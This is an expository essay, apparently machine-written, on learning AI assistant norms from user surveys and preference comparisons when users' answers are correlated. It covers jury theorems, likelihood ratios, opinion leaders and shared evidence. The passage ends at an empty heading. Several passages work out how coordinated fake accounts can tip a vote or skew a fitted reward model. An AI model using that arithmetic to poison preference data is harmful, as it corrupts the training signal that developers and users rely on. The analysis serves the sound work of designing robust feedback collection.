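# Learning norms from many users when the users are not independent

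## What a count of users can show

Companies that build AI assistants learn from users by running surveys, collecting ratings and asking which of two answers is better, then adjusting the assistant to match. These methods all rely on the number or share of users who give the same input. The more people agree, the more firmly the system adopts what they agree on. People were asking whether agreement deserves that weight long before AI. The Marquis de Condorcet treated the question mathematically in 1785, in his work on majority votes, and philosophers and economists have since asked it about witnesses, experts and electorates. The answer depends largely on whether people reached their opinions independently, and on what one takes those opinions to be evidence of.

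### One survey, four histories

Take an invented case. A company asks 1,000 users whether its assistant should correct their factual mistakes unasked, and 900 say yes.

Developers face this choice in practice. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 300 false claims, first on their own and then inside a routine work request that discouraged extra comment. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the claims when they appeared alone and 10% when they appeared inside a request. Companies also ask the public about such defaults. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts. OpenAI then adopted some of the rule changes based on these rankings and deferred or rejected others.

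The 900 yeses could have very different origins. Perhaps each user thought about the question alone, drawing on experience of being corrected or left uncorrected. Perhaps most of them had read the same article that week about an assistant that let someone's mistake pass, and the article influenced their answers. Or perhaps one campaign runs 850 of the accounts. Computer scientists call these Sybil accounts, meaning many accounts that one person or organisation runs and presents as different people. If all 850 said yes, only 150 real users remain, and they split 100 to 50 against the proposal. Perhaps instead every user is real, but many answered to steer the product. Someone who wants corrections only on medical questions might say yes to everything because she expects the company to do less than users ask for. Her answer is a strategic report, which is an answer that a person gives for its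 effect on the outcome, whether or not it states what she believes or wants.

The company's spreadsheet looks the same in all four cases.

### Evidence of what?

A yes might be evidence that unasked correction is right, or that it helps people, say by leaving them with fewer false beliefs. It might be evidence of an existing social norm, meaning that people already expect an assistant to behave this way. Or it might show what the users want. These can differ, because people can want a feature that does them no good or one that they believe others would find rude.

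The norm is the least obvious of the three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, on which people follow a social norm because they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they ought to. A tally of private opinions can therefore miss a norm. The entry cites a 1972 study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet the same landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would. Their estimate is the figure that bears on the norm. To learn about a norm of correction, the company would have to ask users what they think other users expect.

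Nine hundred users who sincerely say yes may also be answering several different questions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 people's own descriptions of how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some meant a willingness to voice unpopular views. The paper also points out that people who only choose between two answers cannot indicate whether they are stating a personal preference or a view of the public good.

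How the company should ask also depends on what it wants to learn. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates evidence about facts from evidence about a community's beliefs or preferences. For facts, Coyne argues, developers should look for people with relevant knowledge, and agreement among them is an encouraging sign. For a community's views, developers need a representative sample, and disagreement is part of what they are measuring. Coyne adds that a representative group might instead have the authority to decide, as a legislature does. Its majority would then give the company a reason to act, but the count would not be evidence that anything is true.

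The history of the 900 answers affects each reading of the count differently. If an article persuaded 700 people to want corrections, the count is still a fair record of what they want, but it is much weaker evidence that corrections help. Sybil accounts make the count unreliable on both readings.

### How strong is the evidence?

The likelihood ratio is a standard measure of evidential strength. It is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if a rival hypothesis is true. The evidence supports the hypothesis over its rival when the ratio is above 1, and a higher ratio means stronger support. According to the encyclopedia article *Statistics, Foundations of*, the philosopher Ian Hacking called this rule the law of likelihood.

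Suppose that each user's competence, the probability that one person's judgment is correct, is 0.6. If unasked correction helps people, a user says yes with probability 0.6; if it does not, she says yes with probability 0.4. One yes then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which is mild support. One no has a ratio of 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. When users judge independently, their ratios multiply, so nine yeses and one no from ten users give

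$$1.5^9 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 1.5^8 \approx 25.6.$$

Someone who started at even odds should now be about 96% confident that correction helps, and someone who started at four to one against should be about 86% confident.

For 900 yeses and 100 noes, the same arithmetic gives 1.5 to the power of 800, a number with 141 digits. So lopsided a count should make us suspicious. If a thousand users each had a competence of 0.6 and judged independently, about 600 would say yes, with a standard deviation of roughly 15, and 900 would be all but impossible. A likelihood ratio only compares two hypotheses, and both can fit the data badly. Either these users are far more competent than 0.6, or something has pushed their answers in the same direction.

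The campaign's 850 accounts would have said yes whether or not correction helps anybody, so each of their answers has a ratio of exactly 1 and carries no information about whether it helps. On the same assumptions, the remaining 50 yeses and 100 noes have a combined ratio of about 640 million to one *against* the practice.

The ratio also depends on the hypothesis. If people who want corrections say yes 95% of the time and people who do not want them say yes 10% of the time, a user's yes has a ratio of 9.5 as evidence that she wants corrections. The same yes may have a ratio of only 1.5 as evidence that correction helps.

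### Why separate answers can still be dependent

Multiplying ratios is valid only if users' answers are conditionally independent, meaning that once the truth is given, one user's answer does not help predict another's. In symbols, this condition is P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C), where A and B are two users' yes answers and C is the truth.

The qualification "once the truth is given" is needed because competent jurors' opinions are nearly always correlated without it, as Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) observe in *Independent Opinions?*. One juror's guilty verdict makes it more likely that the defendant is guilty, and so more likely that another juror will say the same. That correlation is harmless because it arises from both jurors responding to the truth. Correlation becomes a problem when something else influences them both. In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, sunny weather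 puts every juror in a lenient mood. Even someone who already knows that the defendant is innocent can then treat one juror's vote to acquit as evidence of sunny weather, and therefore of how the next juror will vote.

The weather here is a common cause, something that influences several people's answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists others: shared evidence such as a witness report, a shared language or method, and shared circumstances such as noise or heat. Users of one assistant have many common causes, since they see the same news and product announcements and all read the survey question in the same words.

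A company can stop users from influencing one another's answers by keeping them apart, with private screens, no discussion and no running total. The answers may still not be independent, because these precautions don't remove causes that affect many users' answers at once.

Suppose all 1,000 users have read the same article about unasked correction. The article is favourable with probability 5/8 if correction helps people, and 3/8 if it does not. Nine readers in ten side with the article, each in private. Each user is still right with probability 0.6, because 5/8 × 0.9 + 3/8 × 0.1 = 0.6. But if correction does help, learning that one user said yes raises the probability that the next will say yes from 60% to 85%, even though no user has seen another's answer. The first yes is a strong hint that the article was favourable, which makes another yes more likely.

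Nine yeses out of ten now have a likelihood ratio of about 1.67, compared with 25.6 when the users were independent, and 900 out of 1,000 have the same ratio of about 1.67. Ten answers already make it practically certain that the article was favourable, so more answers add almost nothing. The evidence is then limited by how well a favourable article indicates the truth, and the likelihood ratio for that is 5/8 divided by 3/8. All the users together are therefore barely more informative than one of them, whose yes had a ratio of 1.5.

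The count also does not reveal the problem. Readers of a favourable article would produce about 900 yeses, and 1,000 independent users with a competence of 0.9 would produce about the same number if correction helps. The two explanations fit the survey about equally well, but the likelihood ratios they imply differ by more than 700 orders of magnitude.

### How a system learns from users

Besides surveys, developers use preference learning, which trains a system on people's comparisons or ratings of its outputs. For language models, the usual form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

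The count begins with a person who sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In the running case, a user might ask for a short speech and get a date wrong in the request; one answer points out the error and the other writes the speech without mentioning it. Companies have mostly paid annotators to make such choices, but ordinary users make them too. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes how ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two responses and asks which is preferable.

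Next, the developers fit a reward model, a second model that learns from the comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for the prompt x, and r is the score. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a larger gap between the scores makes the choice more predictable. If people prefer the answer with the correction in 900 of 1,000 comparisons, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2.

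Finally, the developers train the assistant to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model but use the same comparisons and formula.

The count enters at the fitting step. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lay out, the usual procedure chooses the scores that maximise

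$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big),$$

where y_w is the answer the person preferred and y_l the one the person passed over. Every comparison contributes one term, with the same weight, whoever made it and for whatever reason. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the procedure treats each comparison as a separate observation, just as the calculation with independent users did. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this independence among the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model and adds that practice often violates the assumptions. Liu and colleagues point to a further one, that all annotators share the same underlying preferences, and regard sound inference from dependent and varied comparisons as a largely open problem.

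If the running case were a set of comparisons, the campaign's 850 accounts would contribute 850 terms to the fit. The fitted score gap would be 2.2 with a standard error of about 0.1, as if a thousand people had judged independently. Without those accounts, the gap would be about −0.7, and training would push the assistant towards leaving mistakes alone.

Some methods assess individual users. Cai and Li, for example, estimate how attentive each user is and discard the labels of those who seem to click at random. But their model still multiplies probabilities across users as if they were independent, so it can't account for the influence of an article that many of them have read. Users who follow a common plan may also be very attentive, in which case the method would keep their labels.

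### Where the views part

Defenders of large crowds cite jury theorems, mathematical results that relate the reliability of a group's vote to the group's size and members, and argue that numbers still help when members' votes are partly correlated. Critics hold that a crowd can be no better than the evidence its members share. Philosophers of testimony disagree about whether someone who repeats another person's opinion adds any support to it. Others hold that most user input records wants and expectations, so a shared source does little harm, and the main worries are who gets to answer and whether they answer sincerely. Sincerity is a topic in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. These disputes depend on whether users have a fact to be right about and, more practically, on how much a system can learn from the answers alone about where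 they came from.

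## The case for trusting large crowds whose members are partly correlated

Condorcet's theorem concerns a group that decides by majority between two answers, one of which is correct. If the members judge independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of choosing correctly, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

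With a competence of 0.6, a majority of three voters is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.$$

That is hardly better than one voter, but with 101 voters the figure is about 0.98. A majority of very weak judges can be just as reliable if there are enough of them. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, gives the example of 10,000 voters with a competence of 0.51, whose majority is right with probability 0.98.

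The limit follows from the law of large numbers. If each voter is independently right 60% of the time, the share of correct votes settles near 60% as the crowd grows. The standard deviation of that share is 28 percentage points for three voters, about 5 for 101 and about 1.5 for 1,000. The majority is wrong only when the share drops below 50%, ten points under its average, which hardly ever happens in a large crowd.

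The steady rise in accuracy with group size has a different explanation. Adding two voters to an odd-sized group can change the result only if the existing margin is one vote. The new voters then correct a wrong majority if both are right, or overturn a right majority if both are wrong. Multiplying out the probabilities shows that the correction is more likely by a factor of p/(1 − p), where p is each voter's competence. At a competence of 0.6, that factor is 1.5. Below 0.5, the factor is less than 1 and accuracy falls as the group grows, so 101 voters with a competence of 0.4 are right about 2% of the time.

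Real voters differ in competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the theorem's conclusion about large groups still holds if the voters are competent on average, so the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. But accuracy may not rise steadily along the way. If two people with a competence of 0.55 join an expert with a competence of 0.9, the majority of the three is right only 75% of the time, which is worse than the expert alone. The majority of a thousand people with a competence of 0.55, however, is right more than 99.9% of the time.

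### What a majority is worth after the vote

All these figures are probabilities before anyone has voted. A company that holds a survey result needs the reverse, the probability that the majority is right given the votes it has received. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, takes up a formula of Condorcet's for this and adds the prior probability, which Condorcet had left out. The likelihood ratios of independent votes multiply as before, so after h yeses and k noes,

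$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{h-k}.$$

For a given competence, the strength of the evidence depends on the margin of votes, not on the size of the crowd or the percentage in the majority. At a competence of 0.6, a vote of 10 to 0 multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58, and so does a vote of 505 to 495. In List's example, 507 to 493 is stronger evidence than a unanimous 12 to 0, because the margin is 14 rather than 12.

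List concludes that a special majority should be defined by the margin between votes for and against, rather than by a proportion of the votes. Suppose that the prior probability of guilt is 0.001, each juror's competence is 0.6, and the court wants to be 99% sure before it convicts. It needs a margin of at least 29 votes, which could be 29 jurors out of 29 or 315 out of 600. A fixed two-thirds requirement fits this model badly because, when yes is the right answer, about 60% of a large crowd with a competence of 0.6 will say yes, and the larger the crowd, the more likely it is to fall short of two thirds. A company that adopted a feature only with two-thirds support would have the same problem if it were using the vote to find out whether the feature helps people, though it might have other reasons for the rule, such as protecting a minority.

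Most people will still feel that ten out of ten is better evidence than 505 out of 1,000, and they have a point. As with the 900 yeses in the company's survey, neither hypothesis fits the result. With a competence of 0.6, we would expect about 600 yeses under one hypothesis and 400 under the other, and 505 is more than six standard deviations from both. The formula takes that competence as given, but a sensible reader who saw this result would start to doubt it.

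Suppose instead that the company knows only that its users share some competence between 0.5 and 1, and treats every value in that range as equally likely. It must then average over those values when it computes each likelihood, so the proportion of yeses matters as well as the margin. A vote of ten yeses to none now multiplies the odds by 2,047, while 505 to 495 multiplies them by about 1.7. The unanimous vote is evidence both for yes and that these voters are good judges. The near-tie suggests that they do little better than chance, in which case a majority of ten is very weak evidence.

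Not knowing the users' competence also makes their votes correlated from the company's point of view, even if every user judged alone. If one user turns out to be right, the company should raise its estimate of the competence they share, and so expect the next user to be right too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a jury theorem for voters like these, whom an observer cannot tell apart. Under one additional assumption, larger groups are more reliable, but they never become infallible.

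The margin formula also assumes that people are equally likely to be right whether the true answer is yes or no, and List shows how much depends on this. Suppose users are inclined to agree with survey questions, so that 70% say yes when unasked correction helps people and 40% say yes when it doesn't. Each yes then multiplies the odds that correction helps by 1.75, and each no halves them. A vote of ten to nothing multiplies the odds by about 270. But a bare majority of 505 to 495 is evidence against correction by more than 10²⁶ to 1, because 505 is much nearer to the 400 yeses expected if correction doesn't help than to the 700 expected if it does.

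### How much correlation a majority can absorb

Condorcet's argument needs the share of correct votes to settle down as the crowd grows. Correlated errors work against this. If c is the average correlation between the errors of two voters, once the truth is given, the variance of the share among n voters is

$$p(1-p)\left[\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,c\right].$$

The first term shrinks as voters join, but the second shrinks only if c does. For 1,000 users with a competence of 0.6, an average correlation of 5% raises the standard deviation of the share of correct votes from 1.5 percentage points to 11, so the share can easily fall below 50%.

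Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that large majorities still find the truth if the average covariance between voters is small enough, a result that Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, extends to many other voting rules. How small is small enough depends on what one asks of the crowd. If it need only match a single member, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far below its average, supplies a threshold. A very large crowd is at least as reliable as one of its members whenever

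$$c < \left(\frac{p - 1/2}{p}\right)^2.$$

This threshold is about 2.8% at a competence of 0.6 and about 14% at 0.8. The inequality guarantees safety below the threshold, but some crowds also perform well when they are above it.

Pivato requires more for the crowd to become practically certain to be right. Each voter's expected vote must favour the right answer by at least a fixed margin, which for a yes-or-no question means that each voter's chance of being right must exceed one half by some fixed amount. The average variance of the votes must grow more slowly than the population, which is always true of yes-or-no votes. The average covariance between different voters' errors must fall towards zero as the population grows, however closely correlated individual pairs of voters remain.

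This last condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the crowd itself. Suppose that 1,000 users work in teams of 50, and that members of a team always give the same answer while the teams judge independently. Two users picked at random share a team about 4.9% of the time, which is also the average correlation, and the survey in effect has 20 voters. If the crowd grows to 100,000 and the teams stay at 50, the average correlation drops to 0.05%. The survey then has 2,000 independent teams, and at a competence of 0.6 their majority is practically never wrong.

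Pivato proves a similar result for social networks in which only direct contacts have correlated errors. The result holds if the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the population, so a few people can have enormous numbers of contacts as long as the average stays low. Limiting correlation to direct contacts is a strong assumption, because a popular reviewer can mislead two followers who have never met. When correlations reach beyond direct contacts, Pivato requires them to weaken with distance quickly enough to offset the growing number of people at each distance. A reviewer with a million followers puts them two steps away from one another and correlates their errors at that distance.

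Pivato also finds that discussion leaves an otherwise reliable crowd reliable as long as nobody is too influential. In the model, members repeatedly revise their opinions towards those of the people they listen to. Negative correlation makes a crowd more reliable, because one voter's mistake makes another's less likely. Pivato suggests that exposure to opposing views can produce negative correlation, but warns that correlation within each camp may reduce reliability more than the opposition between camps increases it.

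Sven Berg and Ladha studied correlation that spreads from voter to voter, using urns. In one version, the urn starts with three balls marked "right" and two marked "wrong". Each voter draws a ball, votes accordingly, and puts it back with another ball of the same kind, so every vote makes the next voter more likely to agree. Each voter is still right with probability 0.6, but any two voters have a correlation of 1/6, which does not shrink as more people vote. A majority of three is right about 63% of the time, and a majority of an infinitely large crowd about 69%. According to Pivato, Berg and Ladha found that in general, with urns of this kind, the group does better than the individual but does not approach certainty. If voters keep the balls they draw, each right vote makes the next slightly less likely, and the majority does approach certainty.

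Small groups whose members are correlated can become less accurate as they grow. *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026) starts from a model in which every pair of jurors has the same correlation and there are no further dependencies among three or more. The model's formula implies that three jurors do better than one only if the correlation is below one third. If each juror is right 55% of the time and the correlation is 0.4, three jurors are right 54.5% of the time and five are right only 52%. Kaniovski and Zaigraev then let the jurors learn over time, while a growing consensus correlates their judgments and holds back their learning. In the long run, juries of three or five do worse than someone learning alone, while juries of seven or more can do better once they reach a critical size.

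This warning applies more to a panel of five annotators than to a survey of thousands, because the model cannot represent a correlation above 2/(n − 1) in a group of n. For 1,000 users, that maximum is 0.2%. The limit must be at least partly due to the model's exclusion of dependencies among three or more people. Kaniovski and Zaigraev attribute it mainly to treating the jurors as interchangeable, but the voters in the urn example are also interchangeable, and their correlation is 1/6 at any group size.

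### More than two answers

A survey might ask whether the assistant should correct every mistake, only serious ones, or none. With three options, few people may have a better than even chance of choosing correctly. Christian List and Robert Goodin showed in 2001 that the option with the most votes is still almost certainly correct in a large enough crowd, provided that votes are independent given the truth and each voter is more likely, by some fixed minimum, to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one.

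For example, if each of 1,000 independent users has a 40% chance of choosing the right option and a 30% chance of choosing each of two wrong ones, the right option gets about 400 votes and each wrong one about 300. The right option comes first well over 99% of the time, although most users choose wrongly. If one wrong option is slightly more likely to be chosen than the right one, say 40% against 35%, the same 1,000 users reach the wrong answer more than 95% of the time, and a larger crowd almost always does. Pivato's theorem extends the favorable result to correlated voters, on the same condition that their average covariance shrinks toward zero as the crowd grows.

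### Following a leader

In a 1989 model by Philip Boland and colleagues, each voter copies the same opinion leader with probability r and otherwise votes on their own judgment, which is right with probability p.

If the leader is right, a voter is right with probability r + (1 − r)p, and copying does no harm. If the leader is wrong, the copiers are wrong as well, and a voter is right with probability (1 − r)p. A large crowd outvotes a mistaken leader only if that figure is above one half, which means

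$$r < 1 - \frac{1}{2p}.$$

At a competence of 0.6, the threshold share of copiers is 1/6, or about 17%. If one voter in ten copies the leader, then when the leader is wrong, 54% of votes are still correct and a crowd of 1,000 has a correct majority more than 99% of the time. If one in four copies, only 45% of votes are correct when the leader is wrong, so the majority is almost always wrong too. Above the threshold, a large crowd is right as often as the leader is. At a competence of 0.55 the threshold is 9%, and even for very competent voters it stays below one half.

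The model also shows that average correlation alone does not determine how well a crowd does. If the leader is as competent as everyone else, the correlation between any two voters is r². When r is 10%, the correlation is 1%, however large the crowd becomes. Pivato's condition fails because the correlation never fades, yet the crowd's chance of being right still approaches 100%. At the threshold itself, r² is 1/36, or 2.8%, the same figure that the Chebyshev inequality gave. A leader is the worst case that inequality allows for, because all the errors occur together. The urn had six times as much correlation, and its crowd still did better than a single voter.

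Estlund argues that people can defer to a leader and still be independent of one another. John Rawls objected in 1971 that discussion makes votes dependent, so the jury theorem does not apply. Estlund thinks this objection is too quick, because the theorem requires only that one voter being right does not make another more likely to be right. In Estlund's example, a leader who does not vote is right 80% of the time, and two voters each agree with the leader 60% of the time and are right 60% of the time.

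| | Both voters right | Only one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader right | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Leader wrong | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The probability that both voters are right is 0.26 + 0.10 = 0.36, which equals 0.6 × 0.6, so their successes are independent. Estlund compares them with voters who ignore the leader and are right only 55% of the time. Deferring to the leader has made these voters right more often without making their successes dependent, so a jury theorem that assumes independence can still apply.

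The arithmetic is correct, but the case is peculiar. The two voters are always right or wrong together when the leader is wrong, but their errors coincide less often than they would by chance when the leader is right, and these two patterns cancel. They cannot cancel this way if the leader is the only thing that connects the voters. In that case, the voters are independent only if they are equally accurate whether the leader is right or wrong. Voters who copy the leader cannot meet this condition unless the leader is never wrong.

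Estlund accepts that voters who defer blindly are not independent. An example is someone who agrees with a newspaper's editorials seven times out of ten but picks the seven no better than at random. If the newspaper is right 70% of the time, this reader is right 58% of the time. To defer this much and still be independent, the reader would have to be right at least 70% of the time, which requires a good sense of when the newspaper is wrong. Estlund has shown that agreement with a leader is poor evidence of harmful dependence. This is a reason for caution before discarding the answers of everyone who agrees with a popular reviewer, but it gives little reason to trust the answers of people who simply copy her.

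*Are good leaders truly good* reaches the paradoxical conclusion that good leaders may be bad for a democracy that aims at correct decisions, because the jury theorem can fail when a leader's opinions are reliable. Boland's model shows one way this could happen. Suppose a leader is right 80% of the time and voters who decide for themselves are right 60% of the time. If one voter in ten copies the leader, a large crowd is almost always right. If the leader's good record leads three in ten to copy, those voters become more accurate individually, but the crowd is right only 80% of the time.

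Kaniovski and Zaigraev describe a related model that Mulligan published in 2024. In it, a leader's influence raises both the voters' competence and their dependence, and unlimited influence is never optimal.

### Which conditions users can meet

Hawthorne argues in *Voting in Search of the Public Good* that people can debate a question freely and still vote independently, provided that each then votes on their own best judgment. On this view, factions and slavish loyalty to leaders undermine independence. Users could often meet this standard of independence, but it is not quite enough, because people who have read the same favourable article may each vote on their own best judgment and still make the same mistake.

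Users come closest to the theorems' conditions when they report on separate experiences. If the company asks users whether a particular correction helped them, each answers about a different conversation and a different mistake. Colleagues and friends may influence one another, but such groups stay small while the user base grows, so the average correlation between users falls. Asking whether corrections help people in general is less promising, because many users will know only what they have read. If they all rely on the same evidence, its quality limits what they can find out, however many of them there are.

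The company also needs to check users' competence question by question. Users may be good judges of whether an answer was clear but poor judges of whether a drug dosage was correct, and in the second case a larger crowd can be more reliably wrong. The company could estimate users' competence, and any tendency to answer yes, by including some questions whose answers it already knows.

A coordinated campaign breaks the conditions differently. Its accounts give the answer they were told to give regardless of the truth, so their competence is zero on any question where the campaign is wrong. Suppose 1,000 honest users have a competence of 0.6. About 600 answer correctly and 400 do not, so 200 campaign accounts are enough to tie the vote. That is one sixth of the 1,200 accounts, the same threshold as for copying a mistaken leader, and for the same reason.

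Adding users helps only if the campaign's share of accounts falls. Against 850 hostile accounts, the company would need more than 4,250 honest users to expect a correct majority. If the campaign always controls 20% of accounts, adding users makes the majority less likely to be right. It is right about 7% of the time with 1,000 accounts and almost never with 10,000.

Smaller campaigns can do harm without changing the winner. If 60% of honest users prefer the answer with the correction, and a campaign against the truth controls 10% of accounts, 54% of all users still choose correctly. A crowd of 1,000 then gets the right majority more than 99% of the time. But a reward model also learns from the size of the majority, and the campaign cuts the fitted score gap from about 0.41 to 0.16. Anyone who infers confidence from the vote margin is even more exposed. If each user is assumed to be right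 60% of the time, ten extra accounts multiply the odds in favor of their answer by 58, and thirty multiply them by more than 190,000.

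## The case that a crowd is no better than the evidence its members share

Pivato's result implies that a large crowd is almost certain to be right, but it applies only if the average correlation between members' errors falls toward zero as the crowd grows. Evidence that everyone shares prevents this, because it influences every new member too. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, work out how reliable a majority is in that situation.

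Suppose the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and the jurors believe it could not have got there without the person. According to Condorcet's theorem, a large enough jury would still almost certainly acquit. That would make sense if each juror had inspected the scene and found new evidence. But the law generally forbids jurors to use anything beyond the exhibits and testimony they all share, so an extra juror adds another interpretation of the hair but no new facts.

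### From the truth to the evidence to the votes

In the classical model, the truth influences each vote directly. Dietrich and List add an intermediate step, in which the truth influences the body of evidence and the evidence influences the votes. Given the evidence, the votes are independent of one another and of the truth.

The ideal vote on a body of evidence is the vote the best possible interpreter would cast without knowing the truth. Each juror has a better than even chance of casting the ideal vote, and this chance is the juror's reading accuracy. It differs from competence, the chance of being correct, because evidence can be misleading, meaning that even the ideal vote is wrong.

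As the jury grows, its majority becomes practically certain to match the ideal vote, by the law of large numbers. The probability that the majority is correct therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Adding jurors cancels out individual mistakes in interpreting the evidence, but it can't correct for misleading evidence.

Suppose the evidence misleads one time in five and each juror's reading accuracy is 0.7. A single juror is right with probability

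$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62,$$

where the second term covers jurors who misread misleading evidence and so reach the right answer by luck. The table compares majorities of such jurors with majorities of independent jurors who are also right 62% of the time.

| Jurors | All share the same evidence | Each has separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 67% | 68% |
| 11 | 75% | 80% |
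| 101 | 80% | 99% |
| 1,001 | 80% | over 99.9% |

The two kinds of jury perform similarly when they are small. The gap is wide in large juries, and adding more jurors never raises the first kind above 80%.

How much a crowd helps depends on how hard the evidence is to interpret. If each juror read the evidence correctly 95% of the time, a single juror would be right 77% of the time and a huge jury 80%. If each read it correctly 55% of the time, a single juror would be right 53% of the time and a huge jury still 80%. The cap also applies when some jurors miss part of the evidence, such as a defendant's smile, as long as everything they know comes from the same body of evidence.

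Shared evidence also limits how confident an observer can be after seeing the votes. In List's formula for independent votes, each extra vote of margin multiplies the odds of guilt by the same factor, so the odds can grow without limit. In Dietrich and List's model, with the numbers above, a margin of one vote multiplies the odds by 1.6, a margin of five by 3.8, and a margin of ten by just under 4. The multiplier never exceeds 0.8/0.2 = 4. An observer who starts at even odds can therefore never be more than 80% sure of guilt, and a court that required 95% certainty could not convict even if ten million jurors voted unanimously. Such a court could convict only if the evidence misled less than one time in twenty.

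In a very large jury of this kind, a 70–30 vote is also as informative as a unanimous one. Either result makes it practically certain which way the evidence points, and the votes contain no further information about guilt.

### Independence and competence pull apart

Dietrich (2008) argues in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* that the theorem's two conditions hold for different kinds of probability. This answers a possible objection from the theorem's defenders, that both conditions seem to hold because judges get most cases right and do not look at one another's ballots.

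If we take one particular case and hold fixed everything that could affect several judges at once, including the evidence, their discussion and the temperature of the room, only private factors can still vary, such as how well each judge slept. The votes are then independent, but the judges may not be competent on this case. In a handbook chapter, Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera recording. Most jurors will get that case wrong, and those who get it right may do so because they were not paying attention.

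An observer usually can't tell whether a case is of this kind. If the evidence strongly suggests guilt, the observer can predict that nearly everyone will vote guilty. The jurors' competence on this case is then close to 1 if the defendant is guilty and close to 0 if not, and the observer can't tell which without already knowing the truth.

Across many cases with varying evidence, judges are plausibly right more often than wrong, because misleading cases are a minority. Dietrich adds that a judge who noticed being wrong most of the time could start voting the opposite way. But across those cases, the judges' votes are no longer independent. In the jury with a reading accuracy of 0.7, an observer who knows that the defendant is guilty initially gives each juror a 38% chance of voting wrongly. If the first ten jurors all vote to acquit, the evidence is almost certainly misleading, and the chance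 that the eleventh will be wrong rises to 70%.

Dietrich also uses this distinction to explain why philosophers disagree about whether discussion before a vote undermines independence. Rawls thought it does, which is true over many cases because discussion gives voters arguments and information in common. Others answered that voters remain independent if they vote alone afterwards, which is true only within a single case, where the discussion is already fixed.

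Holding every common cause fixed can also leave little random variation in the votes. Dietrich observes that if perfectly rational voters share all their evidence, nothing private can change their votes. If a thousand such voters also started with the same beliefs, they would all vote alike and be no more reliable than one.

### Larger crowds are better but still fallible

*Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) drops the assumption that voters are competent on every question. It lets competence vary with the question, so most people may be wrong on some questions. Its result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the competence-sensitive jury theorem, still assumes that votes are independent once their common causes are fixed.

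Competence must, however, be high more often than it is low. Voters must have a competence of 0.6 on at least as many questions as they have a competence of 0.4, and likewise for 0.7 and 0.3 and every other pair of values equally far above and below one half. All voters must also have the same competence on any given question. The probability that the majority is right then rises, or at least never falls, as an odd-sized group grows. It approaches

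$$P\left(p_x > \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\left(p_x = \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

where p_x is the voters' competence on question x. This limit is the share of questions on which people tend to be right, plus half the share on which they do no better than chance. If 80% of questions are easy in this sense and 20% are hard, the limit is 0.8.

In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, competence takes six values.

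| Competence on the question | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions | 10% | 20% | 35% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

One voter is right 57% of the time, the majority of a group of three 59%, and the majority of a very large group 65%, which is the combined share of the first three columns. As a group grows, its accuracy rises on questions where competence is 0.6 and falls by the same amount on questions where competence is 0.4. Overall accuracy rises because the first kind of question is more common here.

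A majority can be less reliable than a single voter even when voters are competent on average. Suppose each voter's competence is 0.99 on half of all questions and 0.49 on the other half. A single voter is right 74% of the time, but a majority of 1,001 is right only about 63% of the time, and this falls toward 50% as the crowd grows. Adding voters barely helps on the first half, where each voter is already almost always right, but on the second half it eventually makes the majority almost certain to be wrong.

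Dietrich and Spiekermann use the theorem to argue that if large crowds are fallible, education and discussion can help democracies by turning hard questions into easy ones. If crowds were infallible, education would hardly affect their decisions, and discussion would mainly threaten their independence. Before asking users for their opinion, a company could likewise show them what happened after past corrections. This would make their answers more alike, but if the examples were representative, a large majority would be right more often.

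### Estimates from one source

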